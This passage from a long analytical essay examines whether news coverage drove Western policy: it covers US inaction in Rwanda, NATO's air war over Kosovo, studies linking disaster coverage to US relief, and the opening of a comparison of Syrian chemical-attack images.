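After the battle in Mogadishu, the Clinton administration adopted a new peacekeeping policy, Presidential Decision Directive 25. According to Graybill, it severely limited American participation in UN operations and ruled out humanitarian intervention unless a vital national interest was at stake. Rwanda had no American bases, little trade and no important ally next door, so it did not qualify.

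The directive took effect only in May 1994, after the Security Council had cut Dallaire's force. It therefore cannot itself explain the American position in April, although people often treat it as the reason the United States did nothing. The administration had already made up its mind after Somalia, and the directive turned that attitude into formal rules. Graybill's description is also incomplete, because the United States sent help to Goma, where it had no vital interest either. Whether Americans might have to fight seems to have mattered most.

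George Moose, the State Department's senior official for Africa, and his deputy, Prudence Bushnell, wanted more peacekeepers with a stronger mandate, but their superiors ignored them. The Pentagon also sent much more senior people to the meetings. In Robinson's terms, policy certainty was still high, because the president and the officials with influence agreed. The evidence for this is better than in many cases of inaction. The American position in the Security Council on 12 April was on record well before coverage peaked, so it is hard to argue that researchers inferred the certainty from the outcome.

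In his chapter for Thompson's collection, Livingston suggests that Clinton's officials also held firm because they believed television had drawn their predecessors into Somalia and were determined not to let it happen again. If he is right, belief in the CNN effect made the government harder to influence, even though that belief rested on a misreading of Somalia. The suggestion is plausible but hard to prove, because the deaths of 18 soldiers in Somalia would have made any administration cautious about Africa, whatever it thought had sent them there.

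### Would more pictures have brought troops?

Dallaire thinks the media might have made governments act. Once the UN had decided not to reinforce him, he says, the media were the only weapon he had left. Hoping to shame governments into acting, he let reporters use his satellite phone, took their calls every evening and considered one good journalist worth a battalion of troops. He blames editors as well as governments for the failure. Thompson argues that fuller and better-informed coverage in the early days might have reduced or even halted the killing by causing an international outcry. Harvey, in *The Invisible Genocide*, examined the three American networks' daily coverage from 6 April to 18 July and concluded that it contributed to the failed response. His method can show that the coverage was poor, but showing its effect on governments would require evidence from inside them.

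Thompson also believes coverage could have helped without any intervention. In his view, the killers took the world's silence as permission, so the presence of more reporters could have restrained them. The killers did care what reporters said, but that did not make them stop. At one press conference a senior police officer berated the BBC for neglecting the government's side, and the militiamen who objected to French radio wanted to kill the reporters. On 11 April soldiers dragged wounded men from their beds in a Kigali hospital and bayoneted them. Annie Thomas, an AFP correspondent, saw it and reported it that day.

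One argument against a media effect on governments is that they already knew what was happening. James Woods, a Pentagon official responsible for African affairs, later said that the American government knew by the second week that the killing was a planned genocide. His statement is more believable because it embarrasses the government he served. Better reports could have told the public something new, but probably not the officials who mattered most in Washington.

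Britain had no embassy in Rwanda, and Dowden writes that Foreign Office staff were reduced to telling the foreign secretary what they had seen on CNN. Accurate reporting could therefore have influenced ministers. But at the end of April, when bodies were filling the Kagera River and Oxfam had publicly warned that a genocide was happening, British diplomats were still resisting the word "genocide". The additional information did not lead them to support a larger force.

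Even newspapers that understood what was happening did not necessarily demand intervention. On 23 April the *New York Times* said in an editorial that events in Rwanda looked very much like genocide. It raised the idea of a UN rapid reaction force, but concluded that without one the world could do little except stand aside and hope. The editorial put hardly any pressure on Clinton to intervene.

The comparison with Somalia fits the popular explanation even less well. Strobel found that the networks' evening news covered the slaughter in Rwanda in April and May 1994 more heavily than it had covered Somalia in 1992, not counting coverage of the troop deployment that December. If the amount of coverage were enough to produce an intervention, Rwanda would have been more likely to get one than Somalia.

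However, that comparison leaves out what the coverage contained. Reporters had presented Somalia as a famine that outsiders could relieve, but they presented Rwanda, at least at first, as a war between tribes. On Robinson's model, more of this distancing coverage would probably have failed too. We can infer less from the networks' record about what three weeks of accurate and sympathetic reporting would have done.

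Polls cited by Graybill suggest that accurate coverage could have mattered. In 1994, 65 per cent of Americans said that the United States should intervene to stop genocide, always or in most cases. During the crisis in Rwanda, 75 per cent supported intervening to give relief, but only 43 per cent supported intervening to change the country's politics. Calling the killing a civil war therefore made intervention look like the less popular kind. But Graybill notes that Americans did not feel strongly enough to protest, and people often approve of a principle in a survey without being willing to accept casualties for it. Chaon recalls that when she returned to her village in France, a fisherman asked her not to talk about Rwanda, because people had seen enough of it at dinner.

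The speed of the killing is another difficulty. In Somalia, two weeks passed between Bush's decision and the first landing. If Ceppi's article of 11 April had caused an outcry and Clinton had decided to act a week later, the same delay would have brought American troops to Rwanda at the beginning of May. By Kuperman's figures, about half of the Tutsi victims were dead by then. Such an operation could still have saved a great many people. Governments could also move faster when they wanted to, since Western soldiers reached Kigali within days to rescue foreigners and then left.

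Better coverage would have been most likely to change decisions that required much less of governments than an American invasion. Dowden thinks that if governments had recognised the genocide sooner, they might have stopped pressing for a ceasefire and encouraged the RPF to take the country quickly. They could also have let Dallaire keep his peacekeepers. The Security Council cut his force three days after daily reports stopped in *Le Monde* and the *Guardian*, and four days before the *New York Times* described a methodical killing across the countryside. Clear front-page reports of the genocide that week might have made the cut too embarrassing to approve, but Belgium was withdrawing its troops anyway, and those who remained would still have needed orders to protect people.

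## Kosovo 1999: pressure for an air war and refusal of a ground war

Five years after he declined to send troops to Rwanda, Clinton led NATO into a war over Kosovo, where far fewer people had died. Kosovo was a province of Serbia where more than four-fifths of the people were ethnic Albanians. The Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, had ended Kosovo's self-government in 1989. For most of the following decade the Albanians resisted peacefully, but in 1996 an armed group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began attacking Serbian officials. Serbian forces raided the villages that sheltered it. From 24 March 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia, the federation that included Serbia, for eleven weeks without sending soldiers to fight on the ground.

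Arguments about television's part in this war often treat two claims as one. The first is that pictures of massacres in 1998 and early 1999 helped to start the bombing. The second is that pictures of refugees that spring put Clinton under pressure to send troops as well. The refugee pictures can't have started the bombing, because Milosevic sharply accelerated the expulsions after it began.

### Counting minutes and massacres

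Babak Bahador has made the fullest case that coverage helped to start the war. His thesis, *The impact of globalization on war* (Bahador 2005), compares news of Kosovo with Western policy over the fifteen months before the first air strikes. He turned it into a book in 2007, subtitled *How the News Media Pushed the West toward War in Kosovo*. *Wpływ efektu CNN na odbiór wydarzeń w Kosowie* (Malinowski 2009), a Polish article on the same subject, reprints many of the book's figures.

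Bahador counted the minutes that the main evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN gave to Kosovo each week from 1 March 1998 to 20 March 1999. The four channels combined gave it about 1,062 minutes, or 2 minutes 45 seconds a day. In nine of the 55 weeks, they broadcast nothing about Kosovo. Coverage jumped after each of three mass killings by Serbian forces. The table lists those jumps with the death tolls and what governments did. It also draws on Lekic (2009), *The Role of Transnational Television in International Political Decision-Making*.

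| Killings | Reported dead | Airtime over the next two weeks | Western response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drenica region, February and March 1998 | 75 to 80 | 5 min 40 s a day | Albright asks for a harder line and gets little support |
| Gornje Obrinje and nearby villages, September 1998 | 36 | 12 min 30 s a day | NATO authorises air strikes on 13 October, then holds off after a ceasefire deal |
| Račak, January 1999 | 45 | 6 min a day | New threat of force, peace talks in February, bombing in March |

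Bahador also recorded which side each story favoured. In the week after the first pictures from Drenica, the four channels ran 22 stories. Half gave both sides' views, nine favoured the Albanians and one favoured the Serbs. The channels ran 22 again in the week after the first reports from Gornje Obrinje, but 17 favoured the Albanians and none favoured the Serbs, and the channels tried to be neutral in only three. By the autumn, viewers were therefore getting a much clearer story about victims and culprits.

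Madeleine Albright, by then Secretary of State, wanted a tougher policy towards Serbia throughout. Congress and the European allies gave her little support after Drenica, more after Gornje Obrinje, and much more after Račak. Bahador attributes this growing support to the coverage. In *Did the Global War on Terror end the CNN effect?*, Bahador (2011) argues that departments and advisers compete over policy, and that unexpected pictures of victims strengthen those who already want to intervene. Officials in the middle then move towards them or lose the argument. He accepts that the pictures did not shift policy on their own, and that they would probably have had no effect if nobody in power had wanted to use force.

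This claim is more modest than the book's subtitle and more believable, but it is also harder to test. Bahador regards division inside governments as normal, so almost any crisis will have an official somewhere who wants to act. He says no political elite was pushing for intervention in Rwanda, although George Moose and Prudence Bushnell were asking for more peacekeepers. Presumably the advocate has to be someone as senior as Albright, but then the theory needs a rule, set before anyone knows the outcome, for how senior the advocate must be.

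### Račak

In January 1999 the KLA ambushed and killed several Serbian policemen near the village of Račak. Serbian forces attacked the village on 15 January and left that afternoon. According to Malinowski, they had invited journalists and international observers to watch, and a spokesman announced that 15 KLA members had died.

The observers belonged to an unarmed mission, led by the American diplomat William Walker, that Milosevic had accepted the previous October. On the evening of the attack they found one dead villager and several wounded. Walker returned the next morning with journalists, and they found 45 bodies. Most were men shot in the head or neck, and they lay in a ditch above the village.

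Serbian officials said the dead had fallen in battle. Malinowski complains that Western media ignored the Yugoslav and Belarusian pathologists who found no sign of a massacre. But Helena Ranta, a Finnish forensic doctor, reported no indication that the dead were anything other than unarmed civilians. They were not in uniform.

Walker's presence made Račak an unusually powerful news story. After Drenica, the Serbian authorities had sealed off the area, and reporters had to start with people who had escaped. At Račak they could film the bodies and interview a visibly shocked American ambassador on the same hillside. His presence also makes the effect of television harder to isolate, because Washington got the news from its own diplomat as well.

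Even so, Clinton's senior advisers changed their minds within days of the killings at Račak. Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* reported in April 1999 that on 15 January, before they knew about the killings, they had turned down Albright's plan for a new threat of force. They adopted it on 19 January. In most of the crises that researchers have used to test the CNN effect, policy drifted for weeks and nobody can say exactly when it changed. Here the same people considered much the same proposal twice within four days, and the main difference the second time was that they knew about the killings.

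The pictures did not necessarily change their minds. More people had died in Drenica, which also received a good deal of coverage, and the United States had not threatened to bomb. By January, however, the Serbs had signed a ceasefire under threat from NATO, and the head of the mission monitoring it had then found the bodies. NATO would have looked weak if it had done nothing, even without cameras there, but the cameras meant that many more people would have seen it that way.

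### Threats older than the pictures

The United States had been threatening Serbia over Kosovo for six years. In December 1992 the Bush administration warned Milosevic that it was prepared to use force there, and the Clinton administration repeated the warning. On 27 May 1998 Clinton told the Albanian leader Ibrahim Rugova, "We will not allow another Bosnia to happen in Kosovo." NATO's defence ministers ordered military planning in June. In September, more than two weeks before the killings at Gornje Obrinje, NATO's secretary-general announced that the plans were complete.

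By 1997 American officials had privately concluded that they could no longer carry out the warning of 1992. In February 1998 the American envoy Robert Gelbard called the KLA a terrorist group, which some Serbs may have taken as permission to attack it. The Monica Lewinsky scandal broke at about the same time, and White House staff worried that any bombing would look like the film *Wag the Dog*, in which a spin doctor invents a war to hide a president's affair. The administration promised Rugova nothing concrete. Its policy was uncertain in Robinson's terms, because it had made a threat but not agreed whether to carry it out. Under his model, media coverage should matter in such a case.

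One piece of testimony suggests that media coverage added to the pressure for an air war. On 30 September 1998 the *New York Times* put a photograph of the Gornje Obrinje massacre on its front page, and a copy lay on the table in the White House situation room while Clinton's advisers met. Richard Holbrooke recalled that the photograph had "a very real effect on the dialogue". The officials decided to press ahead with NATO action without waiting for the Security Council mandate that Britain, France and Germany had thought necessary. Two weeks later NATO issued its first ever activation order, which authorised only the opening phase of an air campaign, against about 50 air-defence targets.

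Holbrooke wanted a tougher policy, so he had reason to remember the photograph as important. He and Albright believed that a ceasefire would hold only if NATO soldiers enforced it, but with elections approaching, Congress would not have supported sending them. They were instead instructed to threaten bombing and offer unarmed observers. If the photograph influenced that meeting, it affected only the decision on air strikes.

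Bahador's own figures also show coverage following policy. The busiest week, with 88 minutes, was the one in which NATO issued its October order, and the next busiest was during the February peace talks at Rambouillet, in France. The week after Račak had 58 minutes. The figure of 12 minutes 30 seconds a day after Gornje Obrinje must therefore include much reporting on the threat to bomb. In his 2011 article, Bahador counted stories about eight conflicts in six American, British and Japanese news outlets and found that Western military involvement was the strongest driver of attention. Stories about the former Yugoslavia rose from 3,715 in 1998 to 13,605 in 1999, the year of the bombing. Afghanistan, with more than four times as many recorded deaths as the former Yugoslavia in 1998, had 883 stories that year.

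Officials had also expected to face the decision again. Albright thought that the October deal had only postponed the problem until fighting resumed in spring, and after Račak she remarked that spring had come early. The massacre and its coverage therefore probably brought forward an argument that the administration would have had within months anyway, and helped Albright win it. They explain less about the bombing, which began more than nine weeks after the bodies appeared on television. By then the talks had failed, and NATO would have had to abandon its threat publicly had it not bombed. On 19 March Clinton urged Americans to remember what had happened at Račak, which shows that the massacre was useful in arguing for war but not that it caused the war.

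In his overview for E-International Relations, Robinson names Kosovo alongside Bosnia as a case where media pressure might have triggered the use of air power. His research on Kosovo cannot support this, because the coverage he studied starts on 1 April, a week after the bombing began.

### A thousand articles and no troops

Robinson asked why the coverage of April and May did not lead to a ground war. He treated the case as one of non-intervention because NATO was bombing daily to make Milosevic accept its terms, and its aircraft gave little direct protection to the people his forces were driving out.

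Between 1 April and 26 May the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran over 1,000 articles on Kosovo, about 18 a day, which was more than twice the rate after the fall of Srebrenica. Kosovo led the CBS evening news almost every day. Reporters encouraged sympathy for the refugees throughout, and in April the newspapers were critical overall of relying on air power alone. Many people in Washington shared the newspapers' view that bombing could not reverse the expulsions. Late in April the Republican senator John McCain tried and failed to force an escalation through a vote in Congress.

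Clinton did not send ground troops, or even authorise attacks by the Apache helicopters that NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had requested to protect the refugees. The administration kept saying that the air war was working and that there would be no invasion.

Robinson compared this with the decision to defend Gorazde in 1995. He coded the framing as the same in both crises, but the government was undecided only in 1995. He therefore ranked the government's certainty above framing, and thought critical coverage might be necessary for an effect but wasn't sufficient.

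The comparison with Bosnia is sound only if the media framed both cases the same way. In a note to the paper, Robinson conceded that television had been mixed on a ground war and that critical television coverage might have forced a change of policy. In a book published two years later, he described the newspapers as critical, network television as less so and CNN as, if anything, supportive of the administration, and he called the pressure for a ground war "at best ambiguous". If that is right, the government was more certain over Kosovo than over Bosnia and the coverage was also gentler, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Coverage of the Bosnian prison camps in 1992 remains better evidence that a determined government can withstand shocking pictures.

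Viewers who saw pictures of refugee families crossing the border could conclude that NATO should send soldiers, or that it was right to bomb the people responsible. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations says that reports of brutality added to public support for the air war. Robinson found that once the newspapers' criticism had subsided in May, sympathetic coverage on the whole helped the existing policy.

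Robinson's judgement about certainty holds up well against the charge that he inferred it from the outcome. From about July 1998 the British government believed that any solution might eventually need ground troops. Ivo Daalder, a former National Security Council official, recalled that Washington was signalling at the time that it would never consider them. The American refusal therefore came most of a year before the refugees. Daalder was speaking afterwards, but Clinton said on the first night of the bombing that he did not intend to put troops in Kosovo to fight a war.

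According to American Foreign Relations, Clinton ruled out a ground war because he worried about how the public would react to American casualties. If so, the prospect of casualty coverage (the "body-bag effect") may have influenced his decision more than the front-page pictures of refugees did.

### Clinton's change of tone in May

On 18 May Clinton said that he would not take any option off the table. There is anecdotal evidence that he decided in late May or early June to launch a ground offensive. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, so nobody knows whether Clinton would have launched it.

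Robinson thought coverage was unlikely to have caused any such change. The papers had been most critical in April, when the policy was firm, and by late May their reports were mixed. If press criticism were going to sway the president, it should have done so earlier. This is a fair use of the timing test, and it suggests that newspaper criticism was unlikely to have been the immediate cause.

It is less convincing as a defence of the model. Planning an invasion and persuading allies to join it both take weeks, so a delay doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Robinson's sample also ends on 26 May, just before the decision may have been made. A more serious problem is that he treats certainty as something a government either has or lacks during a crisis, when it may weaken over time. Clinton was sure about air power while he expected it to work quickly. After two months of bombing, Milosevic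 had still not given in, and hundreds of thousands of refugees could not spend the winter in tents. Those facts would have troubled the White House even without news coverage, though reporters did keep describing them.

The softer language may also have been aimed at Belgrade. Alexander Vershbow, the American ambassador to NATO, told Robinson that the CNN effect in these weeks was "marginal" and that the conflict itself drove policy. He thought coverage of the Apaches' arrival in Albania had inadvertently put more pressure on Milosevic. Clinton could have wanted talk of an invasion to have the same effect, in which case we can infer little from his words in May about how certain he was in private.

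### NATO's briefings and the press abroad

As Robinson's model predicts, NATO answered criticism by promoting its policy harder. Its spokesman, Jamie Shea, gave daily televised briefings in Brussels. On 14 April NATO aircraft hit a convoy of refugees near the town of Djakovica and killed about 70 people, and the alliance gave confused accounts of the attack for days. Tony Blair then sent his press secretary, Alastair Campbell, to help reorganise the press operation, and more staff followed. On 23 April NATO bombed the Belgrade headquarters of Serbian state television, which it called a propaganda outlet, and killed 16 employees.

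The bombing continued despite the pictures of the convoy, so the impediment effect failed here as well. This fits Robinson's view that a government certain of its policy can ignore critical coverage. But his test treats the tone of coverage and the government's certainty as separate, and in NATO's campaign one may have affected the other. A government that is certain of its policy can give reporters one consistent story every afternoon. If television was less critical than the newspapers partly for that reason, certainty reduced the criticism of Clinton as well as helping him ignore it. Nobody has shown how much the briefings affected television's tone.

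Philip Hammond and Edward Herman's collection *Degraded Capability* (2000), which is critical of the war, concluded that the media of the leading NATO countries had "helped build the agenda for war" by oversimplifying and distorting history. Martin Shaw, who had found considerable independence in British television's coverage of the Kurds, replied in his *Review of Hammond and Herman, eds, Degraded Capability* (2009) that the book also oversimplified and distorted history, in the service of a narrow political doctrine. Daya Thussu's *Media Wars and Public Diplomacy* (2000) argues that Western television news, and CNN in particular, consistently reproduced the American agenda. Robinson's finding about CNN agrees with this, but his finding about the newspapers in April does not.

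Content studies like these can't show who persuaded whom. Lekic tried to address this by comparing coverage on CNN International and BBC World with politicians' statements from January to March 1999, then comparing the result with the later crisis in Darfur, Sudan. She concluded that the media can affect how governments reach decisions, but not the content of their policies.

The American newspapers' criticism was also narrow. The complaint Robinson recorded in April was that Clinton was using too little force, and many people in Washington were saying the same. The newspapers' criticism subsided when McCain's bill collapsed and the politicians' debate died down, though refugees were still in the camps.

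## Disaster relief: where the effect of news can be measured

Natural disasters are better than wars for comparing what governments do with and without news coverage. Nobody can rerun the Kosovo war without television to see whether Clinton would have acted differently. But there have been thousands of natural disasters, the American government makes the same kind of decision about each one, and some are left out of the evening news for reasons unrelated to their severity.

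*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), begins with two storms in India. In May 1999 a storm reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims got no American government relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, so its victims received relief.

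Two storms are weak evidence, because the ambassador may have known things about them that don't show up in the death tolls. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002.

### Using the Olympics to isolate coverage

For each disaster, they checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or, from 1995, CNN had mentioned it between two days before it struck and forty days after. The networks covered about 10 per cent of the disasters. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first American agency on the scene, sent relief in 19 per cent.

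Disasters covered on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than those that weren't. This gap is weak evidence that coverage led to relief, because a terrible earthquake attracts both reporters and aid. Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected reduces the gap to 13 to 16 points, but no adjustment can cover everything an official might know. Officials who already want to send relief may also tip off reporters, as relief officials did over Somalia.

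The economists needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes coverage of disasters but has no other connection with relief. They used the Olympic Games. The networks ran 3.6 Olympic stories on an average day of the Games, in broadcasts that mostly lasted half an hour, so they had to drop other stories. But a cyclone that strikes during the Games is no milder than one that strikes a month before. The Games therefore reduce coverage of some disasters more or less at random. If those disasters also get less relief, the lost coverage is the likely reason.

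Their other instrument was "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical broadcast spent on its first three items, averaged over the forty days after a disaster. The first three items took up 16 and a half minutes on 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder. The economists allowed for differences between countries, years, types of disaster and months, because storms and busy news are both seasonal.

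Aid workers knew about this crowding out from experience. Moeller (2006), in *Regarding the Pain of Others*, quotes Toby Porter of Save the Children UK on an emergency in Guatemala that had left 120,000 people homeless. Porter said it was forgotten faster than any other emergency he had known, because the world learned of it on the day an earthquake hit Pakistan and India.

### What the lost airtime cost

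Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates imply that when the top three items take up 2.4 minutes more of each broadcast than usual, about four fewer of 100 otherwise similar disasters get on television and about three fewer get relief. If the lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, about three in four of the disasters crowded out of the news also missed out on relief.

With both instruments and an adjustment for severity, the estimated effect of a news story is about 68 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be below 20 points or close to 100.

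They also calculated how many more deaths would offset the effect of busy news. Each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of relief by 0.78 percentage points, so the 9.77-minute difference between the quietest and busiest periods in the sample lowers it by 7.6 points. A tenfold rise in deaths raises the chance by about ten points, so offsetting 7.6 points takes 5.6 times as many deaths. A flood that killed 560 people when the news was busiest therefore had the same chance of American relief as one that killed 100 when it was quietest. During the Olympics, a disaster needed about three times the usual number of deaths to have the same chance of relief.

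The 68 points apply only to marginally newsworthy disasters, which television covers when little else is happening. Coverage could not change whether relief went to the victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, who were certain to get it, or to those of many small landslides, who were certain not to. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points.

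### Distracted viewers or distracted officials

A big story might distract officials as well as viewers, so relief could fall for reasons unrelated to coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this in several ways. They left out the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had raised political issues, and the Olympic effect on relief was just as strong. They also dropped the one-third of each year's disasters that happened when news pressure was highest, reasoning that a dull week on television doesn't make an official more inclined to declare a disaster. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, but it became much less certain with fewer cases.

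The Olympic evidence is the most convincing because the Games are unlikely to make an ambassador in a flooded capital overlook the flood, although they might slow his superiors in Washington. A disaster during the Games was about five percentage points less likely to get on television and about six points less likely to get relief. The fall in relief is oddly large if the Games affected it only through television news. Chance may explain this, because only 448 disasters overlapped with the Games. Sport may also have pushed disasters out of the newspapers, and the economists accept that their estimates would include any effect of that.

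The study did not establish how a news story leads to relief. Viewers may lobby their representatives, politicians may want favourable publicity, or officials may take a story as a sign that Americans care about the disaster.

### Volcanoes and droughts

News coverage also favours some kinds of disaster over others. The table gives Eisensee and Strömberg's figures for seven types. The last column shows how many people a disaster of each type would have to kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one person.

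| Type | On network news | Received American relief | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages has become well known, but it comes from only 38 cases, and a small error in the underlying estimates would change it greatly. The ranking of disaster types is more reliable. An African disaster also needed about 45 times as many deaths as a European one of the same type to have the same chance of coverage.

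Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that news coverage brings volcano and earthquake victims extra relief at the expense of people in epidemics and famines. The table only partly supports this, because droughts received relief more often than earthquakes with about an eighth of the coverage. Droughts killed and affected far more people on average, and the relief office evidently noticed them without much coverage. News therefore seems to matter most for borderline cases, after officials have dealt with the disasters they consider obviously serious.

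The preference for sudden disasters extends beyond American television. In *Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

### Dollars per article

Earlier researchers had found large correlations between newspaper coverage and aid. In *The politics of humanitarian aid*, Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) analysed American disaster assistance from 1964 to 1995. Each additional *New York Times* story was associated with about half a million dollars more aid for a disaster, and they wrote that one article was worth more aid than 1,500 deaths. This correlation has the same weakness as the 29-point gap in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, so the half-million dollars can't be taken as the effect of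 one article. Drury, Olson and Van Belle also found that the decision to help was markedly political, and the decision about how much to give was less so.

The Communication Initiative's *Agenda-setting and Donor Responsiveness to Humanitarian Crisis and Development Aid* summarizes later work by Van Belle, who found that coverage stopped being a significant influence on disaster aid in about 1990 and seems to have regained its influence during the War on Terror. If so, coverage had no significant influence on disaster aid in the years when Somalia and Bosnia made the CNN effect famous. The finding also fits poorly with Robinson's model, under which coverage should have become more influential when the end of the Cold War left foreign policy less certain. Van Belle's explanation is that officials began handling disasters case by case, which made them harder to influence consistently. Eisensee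 and Strömberg's estimate combines all the years from 1968 to 2002, so much of the effect they found could date from before 1990.

*Media and Humanitarian Aid* (Vandemoortele, Francken and Swinnen, 2007) compared the emergency assistance of four Belgian aid organisations from 2002 to 2004 with coverage in two newspapers. Aid and coverage rose together, but once the researchers allowed for aid influencing coverage, they found no significant effect of coverage on aid. They suggest that the press followed the aid. The study covered only three years, though, and four Belgian aid organisations may not behave like the American government.

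### What aid officials admit

Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021), in *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, interviewed 30 senior officials from 16 large donors. Over half said intense coverage had led their department to give more emergency aid, and only three said this could not happen. The officials said that sudden stories prompted letters from the public and questions in parliament, and that the strongest pressure came from ministers. One minister announced a contribution within hours of an earthquake, before anyone knew where the money would go. New Zealand's written policy lists media interest lasting more than 48 hours as a sign of public concern.

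Nearly all thought that coverage should not affect their decisions, and one said that admitting its influence on the record would be "career limiting". That makes their testimony more persuasive than most. Their testimony also suggests how coverage affects relief decisions, which Eisensee and Strömberg left open.

But the same officials said that news did not affect their annual allocations, which usually make up 70 to 90 per cent of a donor's humanitarian budget. Some gave more to crises that the press ignored, because they believed other governments were following the headlines. On this account, coverage influences only a small reserve for emergencies.

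### Ethiopia, October 1984

On 23 October 1984 the BBC broadcast Michael Buerk and Mohamed Amin's report on famine in Ethiopia. The next day the British foreign secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, announced £5 million for famine relief. Franks (2015), in *From Pictures to Policy*, used released government files to find out what led to the announcement.

The British government had known about the famine for months. Its diplomats had urged senior figures to visit, and aid agencies had lobbied without success. The American embassy in Addis Ababa had warned Washington in April that a very serious situation could develop. Six days before the broadcast, Malcolm Rifkind, a junior Foreign Office minister, sent colleagues a memo headed "Famine in Africa". Few cases pass the timing test so clearly. As with the Bosnian prison camps, the government did little until the pictures were broadcast, then responded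 within a day.

The government's response was much smaller than it looked. Franks found that it provided virtually no new money, and that a minister had to apologise to MPs after the government announced the same funds twice. Within a week of the broadcast, Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, was getting 200 letters a day. Her office insisted that the Royal Air Force fly in food, although this was not necessarily what the Ethiopian relief commission or the aid agencies wanted. It told the defence ministry and the aid department to settle the cost, and they quarrelled over it. Ethiopia was a Soviet ally, and the government refused any longer-term commitment. A House of Commons committee with a Conservative chairman criticised the government's meanness.

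Franks concludes that the Ethiopian case was not, strictly speaking, a strong CNN effect, because British policy did not shift. She is right about development aid and the government's attitude to the regime, but she may underrate the relief, since money taken from another budget could still feed people. It is harder to tell whether someone elsewhere lost that money. Eisensee and Strömberg leave the same question open, because they recorded whether a disaster got relief but not whether the total budget grew.

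Television changed private giving far more. Viewers can donate the same evening, without the agreement of a cabinet or an ally. The musicians' charity Band Aid grew out of the coverage, and Franks thinks that the lasting effects were on charities and their donors. *Media Coverage & Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* gives some idea of the size of such effects from a later disaster. An extra minute of nightly television news raised online donations to a typical relief agency by 13.2 per cent of its daily average, and an extra 700-word story in a leading newspaper raised them by 18.2 per cent.

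### Why relief is easier to influence than war

An American ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 ($50,000 from 2002) without a vote in Congress or an agreement with allies. The relief office already existed and had the authority to act quickly. A declaration could lead to much more money, but nobody had to commit it at the start. In 2002, other American agencies added an average of four dollars for each dollar the office spent.

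Hardly anyone campaigns against disaster relief. In a 1998 survey, Americans gave foreign disaster relief an average priority of 7.4 out of 10. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief at home. Governments can also survive a relief effort that fails. In 2000 Britain sent helicopters to flooded Mozambique at great expense, and they arrived too late to be much use. The press attacked the government, but this was a much smaller political problem than soldiers' deaths would have been.

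All this supports Livingston's point that cheap, safe operations are more open to media pressure, and Clinton's airlift to Goma fits it too. A government's other interests also matter. James M. Scott found that media attention had more influence on American aid for democracy between 1975 and 2010 in countries where the United States had little at stake. But no one has measured the effect of coverage on relief and on war by the same method, so the evidence that cost and danger explain the difference comes from comparing very different kinds of study.

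Eisensee and Strömberg left wars and other man-made emergencies out of their sample. Their method would be hard to apply to these because a general can choose to attack while the world is watching something else, while the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on the news. There are also far too few interventions to detect an effect of this kind. Even with 5,212 disasters, the estimated effect of a story was uncertain by dozens of points, and Somalia, Bosnia and a handful of other cases would provide much less data. The 68-point estimate also can't be applied to a president who is undecided about bombing, as Clinton was in July 1995, because it describes borderline decisions in which saying yes initially cost a few thousand dollars and put almost nobody in danger.

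## Syria 2013–2017: three sets of shocking images and three different responses

The Syrian war allows a narrower comparison than the interventions of the 1990s, which took place in very different wars. Shocking images from Syria reached Western governments three times in four years, and they responded differently each time.

The war grew out of protests in March 2011 against President Bashar al-Assad. Russia and Iran backed him, while Western and Arab states and Turkey armed various rebels. Kidnappings and visa restrictions kept most Western reporters away from the fighting, so local activists supplied much of the footage, which they posted on social media.

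| | Ghouta, August 2013 | Alan Kurdi, September 2015 | Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Activists' videos of gas victims, shown worldwide | One photograph, on front pages the next day | Activists' videos of gas victims, shown worldwide |
| Policy beforehand | Public threat over chemical weapons; advisers divided | European governments at odds over asylum | New president with no settled Syria policy |
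| Expected cost of acting | Possible slide into another Middle Eastern war | Small for donors; larger for states admitting refugees | Low for a single missile strike |
| Response | No strike; Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons | Donations and more places for refugees | Missile strike within 63 hours |
| How long it lasted | Chlorine attacks by April 2014 | About six weeks for donations; years for a British pledge | No lasting change in policy towards the war |

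### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in Ghouta. UN inspectors were already in the capital to investigate earlier allegations, and they reached the sites between 26 and 29 August, during daily five-hour ceasefires. The United Nations (2013) reported clear and convincing evidence that the rockets had contained the nerve agent sarin, and found signs of exposure in almost all the survivors its inspectors assessed. The inspectors had no authority to assign blame, but according to RFE/RL, Britain, France and the United States said the report left "no doubt" that Assad's government was responsible.

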